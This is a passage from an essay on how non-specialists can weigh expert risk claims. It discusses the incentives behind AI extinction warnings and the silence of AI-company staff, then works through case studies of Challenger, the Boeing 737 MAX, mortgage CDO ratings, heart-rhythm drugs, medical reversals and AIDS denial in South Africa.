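Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, the DeepMind scientist Neel Nanda put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 percent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Staff said their fears were sincere and their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. If they are right about their employers, speaking up could slow a career, so the current employees were probably speaking against their own interest.

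But Palisade wanted to let worried people address the public, and staff who weren't worried had little reason to take part. The videos show that some people inside these companies are seriously concerned, though it would take surveys to measure how common that concern is.

### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that technology companies have promoted a myth of men so brilliant that their inventions are beyond most people's understanding and therefore seem dangerous. He also complains that reporters assumed the people who build AI must know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

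Some cynics think the biggest companies want regulation that would make it harder for new competitors to emerge, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China.

One reply is that telling customers your product might kill them is poor marketing. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic even planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list alarming risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. But if Coxon is right that executives sound calmer in public than in private, they are doing the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts.

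People who have left the industry also seem to have little to gain from its publicity. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* names others who left over safety concerns, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024. Some may have kept shares in their old companies. The fear also predates the current sales campaign. Ball himself points to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

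These replies make it unlikely that most of the warnings are a deliberate marketing trick, but they don't answer Ball's suggestion that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth. People can keep a company's beliefs after they leave. Suppose Ball is right, and researchers would fear extinction whether or not the danger was real. Their warnings would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a novice should return to whatever she thought before she heard them, with no reason to go lower. To conclude that AI won't kill everyone, she would need arguments about the technology.

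Many people also doubt the warnings because the companies keep building AI. NDTV lists three reasons why someone who fears AI might still work on it: the benefits could outweigh the risk, making AI safe may require building it, and a less careful rival might otherwise get there first. Anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job could also use these reasons to justify staying. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind before co-founding the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement before slowing down.

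### Safety organisations and sceptics

Safety organisations have interests too. Palisade Research describes its mission as helping people avoid "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". If its staff decided this was very unlikely, they would have trouble explaining to donors why the organisation should exist. The same applies to David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on large-scale risks from AI and told the Los Angeles Times that "we need to stop AI now". Their warnings resemble the case in the second row of the table, unless they come with evidence that outsiders can check. If either said that a feared danger had turned out to be small, that statement would deserve much more attention.

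Sceptics who work for AI companies or invest in them usually have the opposite interest. An investor who expects to profit greatly from AI stands to lose money if governments restrict it, so his confidence that it is safe is weak evidence. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who thinks the extinction arguments are unsound, sits on an OpenAI council. That link is a reason to examine his arguments more closely and give his word alone less weight, just as Hubinger's job is a reason to treat his estimate that way. Sceptics with no money in AI can still have a reputation to defend, especially if they have called the danger imaginary for ten years.

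For chief executives, it is unclear even which answer would benefit them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction. The figure might attract investors by making his product sound powerful, or it might scare them away. If a novice calls it hype when he warns and complacency when he reassures, no statement could pass her test. She should decide beforehand which answer would benefit him, and if she can't, leave his interests out and rely on the other checks.

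### Why silence misleads

Most employees of AI companies say nothing in public about the dangers of AI. They have reasons to keep quiet even if they are worried, so their silence doesn't show that they aren't.

Experts can gain or lose money depending on what they say. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that supports insiders who want to raise concerns, this put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, which was 85 percent of his family's net worth. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in 2024 that a group of whistleblowers claimed OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign restrictive agreements of this kind. Such agreements block criticism but permit praise, so the public hears a favourable selection of what former staff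 think.

Confidentiality terms can also stop an employee from giving the details that would make a warning convincing, so he can only express alarm in general terms. He may also fear that he won't find another job in the industry, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Shares that vest over time give employees a reason to wait before resigning. Mills points out that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their stock first.

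Some employees may be calm because they know only about their own part of the work. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the company was becoming more siloed before she left in 2024.

This silence proves little. Suppose a worried employee has a 2 percent chance of speaking out each year, and an unworried one never does. If an outsider thinks a particular employee is as likely as not to be worried, and hears nothing from him for a year, then by Bayes' rule the outsider should lower that probability only from 50 percent to 49.5. In a company of 1,000 people where half are worried, about ten would speak out that year, and the company could truthfully describe them as 1 percent of its staff.

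If employees had much less to lose by speaking out, their silence would be better evidence. If 70 percent of worried employees were willing to speak out, a year's silence would lower the outsider's estimate from 50 to 23 percent. Companies could reduce what employees stand to lose by letting them keep their vested shares whatever they say, and by exempting safety concerns from confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The AI Whistleblower Initiative regards California's SB-53 and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act as responses to concerns that Kokotajlo helped make public.

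Staff would also need to be able to report concerns to someone outside the company who has the technical knowledge to judge them and the power to demand documents. A manager with a product to release is a poor choice, and so is a regulator who relies on the company's engineers, as American regulators partly did with Boeing. An outside body could learn more by asking every employee the same questions anonymously each year, then publishing the answers and the number who declined to reply. Anonymity would make it harder to tell which answers came from people who understood the risk, but the survey could record what kind of work each person did.

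## Fields that underestimated their own dangers

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. According to his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), he asked three NASA engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two of the engineers' answers worked out at about 1 in 200, and the third was 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

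Experts, or the organisations that spoke for them, have also badly underestimated the dangers of an airliner, a type of mortgage investment and a class of heart drugs. A few failures picked with hindsight can't show how often experts misjudge risks, but investigators studied these four cases closely enough to show which step in the reasoning failed and who already doubted it.

### The Space Shuttle

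Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, gives the range of estimates for losing a Shuttle and its crew as roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The engineers disagreed among themselves. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, estimated those engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The consultant probably had the least to lose and gave the highest figure, though one estimate doesn't prove much.

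The history of other rockets supported the more worried engineers. Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a manned vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

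The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last launch gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight to the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 percent. By the rule of three, the record was compatible with a risk as high as about 12 percent per flight.

NASA had more informative evidence than the number of safe landings. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and after several flights engineers found that hot gas had eroded them. The design did not allow for any erosion. Officials nevertheless claimed a safety factor of three, because the gas had eroded only a third of a ring's radius on one flight, and a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through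 under an ordinary load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

He found the same habit in the work on the main engines. NASA had started from an aviation rule under which a cracked turbine blade counted as a failure. When cracks kept appearing, NASA proposed to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

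Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters, knew the rubber seals in the booster joints were dangerous. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill the crew. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, he and his colleagues advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, because cold rubber is slower to close a gap. NASA officials disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after take-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

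The engineers could have made a stronger case from data they already had. According to the commission's main report, three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F (19°C) or warmer had shown damage, compared with all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder. At the meeting that night, people compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. *Challenger*'s seals were far colder than those on any of these flights. Still, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on handling public warnings of disaster, points out that nobody had large statistical trials, so the decision had to rest on experts' rough judgements.

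NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Over the whole program, it lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million.

An outsider in 1985 could not have read the reports on the seals, but she could have asked why this rocket should be a thousand times safer than rocket engineers' most optimistic estimates for others. NASA had no tests or flight history to justify that figure. Still, she would have been wrong to distrust everything the agency did. Feynman thought highly of how NASA checked the Shuttle's flight software, where an independent team tried to find faults as a suspicious customer would. In all the years of programming, that team had found only about six unexpected errors at the final stage,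 and NASA had treated each as very serious.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes the aircraft's two fatal crashes. In October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

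A flight-control program called MCAS contributed to both Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under the usual guidance, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than once in a billion. That classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds.

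*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing had evidence against this assumption years before the plane carried passengers. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016, the company made MCAS much more powerful and asked the FAA for permission to omit it from pilots' manuals.

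The FAA was badly placed to notice because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Such an arrangement is reasonable because the people who best understand a new design usually work for the company that made it. But these employees still depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

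In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which it expected to grow to about 4,800 planes. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond if the nose went down by itself, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing a year later.

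Even the FAA's estimate of fifteen crashes was probably too low. Spread over 4,800 planes and 30 to 45 years, fifteen crashes is a tiny annual risk per plane, and only a few hundred of the planes were in service that winter. On the FAA's figures, there was only about a 1 percent chance of a second crash by March 2019, when one occurred. That could have been very bad luck, but it is more likely that the FAA had underestimated the danger.

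Before October 2018, a passenger had almost no way to discover any of this. The MAX had the same kind of certificate as planes that deserved it, and even its pilots had not heard of MCAS. After the first crash, she could have learned that a nearly new plane had come down and that Boeing was telling pilots about MCAS, which it had left out of their manuals. That was a reason to be wary, though a single crash can have many causes. After the second crash, she could also see that experts with less at stake disagreed with the FAA. China's regulator grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and Europe's the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March.

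### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks can turn thousands of home loans into securities by pooling the repayments and selling them in slices. Investors in the top slice are paid first, and those in the bottom slice take the first losses. Before 2008, the lower slices were hard to sell, so banks bought them from many different pools, combined them and sliced them again into new securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, reports that rating agencies gave their best grade, triple-A, to about 80 percent of these new securities.

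Standard & Poor's gives its triple-A rating to the safest debts. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the agency estimated that a triple-A collateralized debt obligation had a 0.12 percent chance, or about 1 in 850, of defaulting within five years. About 28 percent of them defaulted.

The agencies assumed that if one mortgage security failed, another would be very unlikely to fail at the same time. A hypothetical CDO shows how much this assumption affects the risk. It contains 100 securities, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. Now suppose that house prices have a 10 percent chance of falling nationwide, and that each security has a 50 percent chance of failing if prices fall and no chance otherwise. Each security still has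 a 5 percent chance of failing overall, but the top slice now has a 10 percent chance of losing money.

Independence matters among mortgage securities for the same reason it matters among experts. A hundred securities that all depend on house prices are not much safer than one.

Some people inside the agencies saw the problem. Gary Witt, a manager at Moody's, developed a rating method in 2004 that directly accounted for correlation, but the company did not apply it to CDOs for another year. He also wanted to check whether Moody's was making consistent assumptions about CDOs and the mortgage securities inside them. His superiors approved the project, but he never got the software he needed because of a contract dispute. He told the commission that his group "had almost no ability to do meaningful research". When Moody's updated its correlation estimates in 2005, it based them on 20 years in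 which house prices had mostly risen. It concluded that two mortgage securities were less likely to fail together than two securities based on credit cards or car loans.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's also failed to act on their own staff's warnings about the mortgage market, according to internal documents that a Senate panel released (Insurance Journal, 2011).

When house prices fell nationwide, borrowers in every region defaulted together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that agencies eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006. They downgraded 20 percent of all American CDO securities in 2007 and 91 percent in 2008. Moody's then raised its correlation assumption to two to three times the earlier figure.

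The rating agencies' conflict of interest was widely known. The banks that created the securities paid for the ratings and could choose which agency to hire. They also hired away the agencies' staff. One Moody's manager, shown a chart of her department's analysts, identified about a quarter who had left to work for banks. Agencies earned more by rating more deals. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, says Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007.

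But many of the people who profited also believed the ratings. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept large amounts of the supposedly safest slices and suffered some of the largest losses. A novice who had asked only whether the bankers were sincere would have found that many were, and might have bought the same securities.

Investors could have been suspicious without understanding the mathematics. Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, while only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. It should have seemed odd that loans to people with poor credit had produced so many investments rated among the safest in the world. The track record cited in sales brochures mostly showed that ratings had rarely changed within a year. Over five years, triple-A ratings on such products had been much less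 stable. Agreement among the rating agencies added little evidence of safety because they used similar methods. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had publicly warned in 2005 about relying on ratings of such complicated products.

### Heart-rhythm drugs

In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs to heart-attack survivors to prevent irregular heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so it seemed plausible that the drugs would save lives. Doctors knew that the drugs could sometimes cause dangerous rhythms themselves, but they generally expected the benefits to outweigh that risk. The mistake was in accepted practice, not in an overall figure that anyone had stated.

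The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether patients lived longer if they took drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The planners worried so little about harm that they first designed the statistical test to look only for a benefit. The trial's monitoring board added a limit for harm before it saw the results.

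*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. A third drug, moricizine, later proved harmful too.

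Doctors who prescribed these drugs could quickly see on a monitor that the extra beats had gone, but they could not tell whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug, because some heart-attack survivors die anyway. Based on the trial's figures, a doctor with 50 such patients should expect about four deaths in ten months if she gives them the drugs and about two if she doesn't. But even with the drugs, there is a 20 percent chance that she will see two deaths or fewer. A good doctor could therefore treat patients for years without noticing that she was harming them.

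Some researchers had reason to worry before the trial. A 1982 study by Velebit and colleagues found that in about one in nine tests, a drug meant to treat dangerous heart rhythms made them worse. Earlier trials of similar drugs were too small to show whether the drugs saved lives, and their results were not encouraging. This evidence did not prove that the common practice was deadly, so the trial was necessary.

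A patient in 1987 would have struggled to reach a better view than her cardiologist, but she could have asked whether anyone had shown that people who took the drug lived longer than people who didn't. An honest doctor would have said no. That alone would not have justified refusing the drug, but she would have known that her doctor's confidence rested on a theory about heartbeats rather than on survival data.

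### When the argument itself may be wrong

Each of these judgements depended on reasoning that could be mistaken, and the stated risk made no allowance for that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including this model error. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument behind the risk figure is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

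Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only figure a risk report gives. To get the overall probability, a reader must also estimate how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely the disaster is if the argument is wrong.

Take the earlier example of a reported risk of one in a billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong. If the disaster would then have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, instead of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives

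0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

which is about one in 100,000. The second term dominates, so the reader would get nearly the same answer if the report had claimed one in a trillion. Making a very small figure even smaller does nothing to reassure her unless it also makes the argument more reliable.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the true error rate should be higher. In another study they cite, about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

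They divide errors into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A model can leave something out even though the theory behind it is sound. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. Finally, the theory itself can be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old at a time when nobody knew that radioactivity heats it from within. If each of these has to be right for the argument to be sound, the probability that it is sound is

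P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. If a reader is 99 percent sure of each, she should be only about 97 percent sure of the argument. By this classification, the rating agencies' main mistake was in the model, since they could do the arithmetic perfectly and still get the wrong answer by assuming too little correlation.

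The formula matters most for arguments that a risk is tiny. Before physicists switched on RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. But the argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. They corrected the argument and still found a very low risk, so a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real.

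*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper does not dispute that anyone could safely ignore a risk that small, but it objects that the chance of a mistake in the number must be vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

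An error in a report could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Allowing for error barely changes a middling estimate. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10 percent risk that becomes 10.001 percent. When the estimate is that disaster is almost certain, allowing for error lowers it.

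Ord and colleagues answer a more serious objection, that their reasoning might forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no argument is certain. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and readers should accept a reported risk of one in a billion at face value. If the method would raise that risk to one in a million, the remaining 10 percent chance that it is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

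Experts can reduce model error by giving several arguments that would not fail for the same reason. In the later safety analysis of the Geneva collider, physicists argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably have an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would not have lasted as long as they have. If each of three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. Real arguments from one field probably share some assumptions, which would make that chance higher, but each new argument still helps.

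A novice will find it hardest to estimate the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Even experts may have little idea of it for a new kind of experiment, but for something more familiar, she can use the record of similar things. If she had thought in 1985 that NASA's managers had a 90 percent chance of being right about the Shuttle, and that its risk was 1 in 100 if they were wrong, her overall estimate would have been about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' figure. To lower it even to 1 in 5,000, she would have had to be 98 percent sure of their reasoning, which is a lot of trust to place in the claim that a crewed rocket must be safe.

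### How the four cases compare

In each case, people observed something that was easy to check and inferred something that was not.

| Case | What people observed | What they inferred | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | Flights landed safely with damaged seals | The damage was tolerable | Cold weather made the damage worse |
| 737 MAX | Pilots could handle similar faults in the tail controls | They would correct MCAS within seconds | MCAS kept reactivating while other alarms sounded |
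| Mortgage securities | Few borrowers defaulted while house prices rose | Securities would rarely fail together | House prices could fall everywhere at once |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Extra heartbeats disappeared | Fewer patients would die | The drugs could cause fatal rhythms |

A non-specialist usually can't judge whether such an inference is sound, but she can often find out whether experts are relying on one. She can ask whether they have counted the harm she cares about or something they expect to go with it. Cardiologists in 1987 had counted irregular heartbeats rather than deaths, and rating agencies in 2006 had counted defaults in good years rather than in a downturn.

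The cases differ in who knew better. Thiokol's engineers and Boeing's test pilot had direct evidence of danger, so an outsider able to defer to them rather than to their managers would have done well. Witt had good reason to doubt the agencies' assumption about correlation, but he did not yet have the data to replace it. No insiders knew the truth about the heart drugs, since even the sceptics could only say that nobody had tested the practice properly.

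Conflicts of interest also explain some of these cases better than others. NASA's managers needed money from Congress, Boeing was competing for sales, and the rating agencies depended on fees from the banks whose products they rated. Drug companies also profited from the heart drugs, but most of the doctors who prescribed them were presumably trying to save their patients and had only a misleading sign of success to guide them. Removing every financial interest from cardiology would not have revealed their mistake. They discovered it because other doctors were willing to test a treatment that most of the profession already believed in, and because medicine had a method that could give a clear answer within a couple of years.

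Ignored warnings before disasters do not show that outsiders should always believe a worried insider, because investigators look for these warnings afterward, when they know which ones mattered. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a safe flight that an engineer wanted to delay. To judge how reliable such warnings are, a non-specialist would also have to count the ones that came to nothing.

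## Cases where experts were right or too alarmed

A list of expert failures is as hard to interpret as a list of ignored warnings, because hardly anyone writes about the occasions when experts were right. Suppose experts make 100,000 judgements about safety in a generation. If one in 100 is badly wrong, historians have 1,000 failures to choose from. If only one in 10,000 is, they still have ten, which is enough for a chapter about four of them. Cases like *Challenger* and the 737 MAX show how experts can go wrong, but they are almost no help in estimating how often that happens.

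To estimate how often experts are right, a non-specialist needs to know how many expert judgements somebody has checked, whatever the result. Few fields have that number. Medicine comes closest, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use.

### How often trials overturn medical practice

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them the practice was no better than a lesser treatment (a reversal), in 138 it was better (a reaffirmation), and the other 79 were inconclusive.

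*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) identified 396 reversals in 3,017 trials, after excluding 19 candidates that later reviews of the evidence contradicted. That is 13 percent of all the trials, but 1,373 of them tested new practices, which cannot be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is about 24 percent. The counts in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals, give a lower share.

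| Study | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

A reversal does not necessarily mean that doctors were harming patients. In one trial from the 2019 catalogue, researchers gave half of about 2,500 stroke patients thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots. Clots formed in 10 percent of those with stockings and 10.5 percent of those without. The stockings did some harm, with adverse events in 5 percent of the patients who wore them and 1 percent of the others, but most patients who wore them were neither helped nor harmed.

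It is easy to read too much into these figures. Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, reported the first study as showing that about 40 percent of current medical practices may be ineffective, but the figure covers only practices that someone had tested. It leaves out those that nobody tests because they plainly work, such as setting a broken leg. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, suggested that researchers may be good at choosing doubtful practices to test, and that prominent journals may favour certain results.

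Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. If researchers test 50 of those 100 and 75 of the 900 that do work, 40 percent of their tests will end in a reversal, although only 10 percent of all the practices don't work. Of the 875 untested practices, about 6 percent don't work. But if doctors resist trials of treatments they like or profit from, the untested practices may be worse than the tested ones.

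So a patient whose doctor recommends an established but untested treatment can't use these counts to work out the chance that it is useless. The counts do show that hundreds of practices in ordinary use, some of them in official guidelines, failed a fair comparison. She therefore has good reason to ask whether anyone has made that comparison for her treatment, though the counts would be a poor reason to refuse it. She also can't apply the percentages to engineering or physics. A field that never tested its practices would have no reversals, so a field with few reversals may be less reliable than one with many.

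### AIDS denial in South Africa

People can also die because someone in power distrusts experts who are right. *Farewell to Peter Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (Hiltzik, 2026) describes Duesberg, the virologist who denied that HIV causes AIDS, as a brilliant scientist whom colleagues had long revered. He called HIV "a pussycat" and blamed AIDS on other causes, notably drug use by gay men.

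In 1999, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, was under pressure to supply zidovudine (AZT), a drug that treats HIV and helps to stop pregnant women passing it to their babies. He announced that the drug was dangerous and that the government would not provide it, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. Duesberg served on his advisory panel, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. The health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic as treatments. The government also restricted the use of another drug, nevirapine, which the country could have had free for five years, and obstructed a $72 million grant from an international fund to one province.

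Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, tried to work out what this cost. For each year from 2000 to 2005, they took the number of people who died of AIDS and multiplied it by the gap between the share of patients the country could have treated and the share it did treat. In 2005, about 320,000 people died. The country treated 23 percent of those in need, and Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that it could have treated 50 percent, so the lives lost that year were

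320,000 × (0.50 − 0.23) = 86,400

The total over the six years is 334,300 lives. At an average of 6.7 extra years per treated patient, that is about 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for mothers and babies gives about 35,000 avoidable infections and another 1.6 million years of life.

The result depends heavily on how many patients a willing government could have reached. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed 5 percent in 2000, rising to 50 percent in 2005, by which time Botswana had reached 85 percent and Namibia 71. If South Africa could have reached only 40 percent, the estimated loss falls to 226,800 lives, and at 70 percent it rises to 503,300. The economist Nicoli Nattrass used the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy, as her comparison. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her estimate as 343,000 preventable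 deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two totals cover different periods, so their closeness is partly luck, but both methods put the loss in the hundreds of thousands.

The estimate of years gained per patient was probably somewhat low. aidsmap's *HIV treatment in South Africa has had "astounding" benefits* reports a later model in which people who started treatment between 2004 and 2011 gained 11 to 13 years each. These figures don't measure Duesberg's own influence, since Mbeki might have refused the drugs even without him.

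An outsider in 2000 could have worked out whom to believe, but not from credentials, because Duesberg was a virologist. She would have had to ask whether he had worked on HIV itself, and according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, he never had.

Sidley (2000) reported in *Mbeki dismisses “Durban declaration”* that more than 5,000 scientists had signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS. Signing takes little effort, though, and most signatories presumably relied on other people's research. The support of South African specialists may have been stronger evidence. One of the organisers of the 2000 AIDS conference in Durban told Health-e News (2000), in *Scientists re-affirm assertion that HIV causes AIDS*, that 160 South African scientists had signed, which he said was most of those in the country who worked on the disease.

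Her best evidence would have been how the two sides dealt with objections. Duesberg had argued that HIV failed Koch's postulates, the traditional criteria for showing that a microbe causes a disease. By the late 1990s, according to *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, studies of infected animals and accidental infections of laboratory workers appeared to have met these criteria. Doctors had also tested zidovudine in pregnant women in a randomised trial, which found much benefit and little risk. The trial measured whether fewer babies caught the virus, which was what a government needed to know.

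*Mono-Causal and Multi-Causal Theories of Disease* offers a charitable reading, on which Mbeki turned to dissenters because a virus alone didn't seem to explain why AIDS was so much more common in southern Africa than in Europe or the United States. On this reading his question was sensible, and poverty may well be part of the answer. But poverty would help explain why the virus spread and harmed people more in some places, which was no reason to withhold a drug that worked.

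A non-specialist who looked first at conflicts of interest could easily have sided with Mbeki, because drug companies stood to profit if HIV caused AIDS. The declaration's organisers tried to address this suspicion by asking scientists who worked for companies not to sign. But people on the other side also had money at stake. *Dangerous medicines* describes South African officials' dealings with promoters of vitamins, herbal remedies and Virodene, a supposed cure made from a toxic industrial solvent. Because there were financial interests on both sides, the non-specialist would have had to rely on the trials instead.

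### Recombinant DNA

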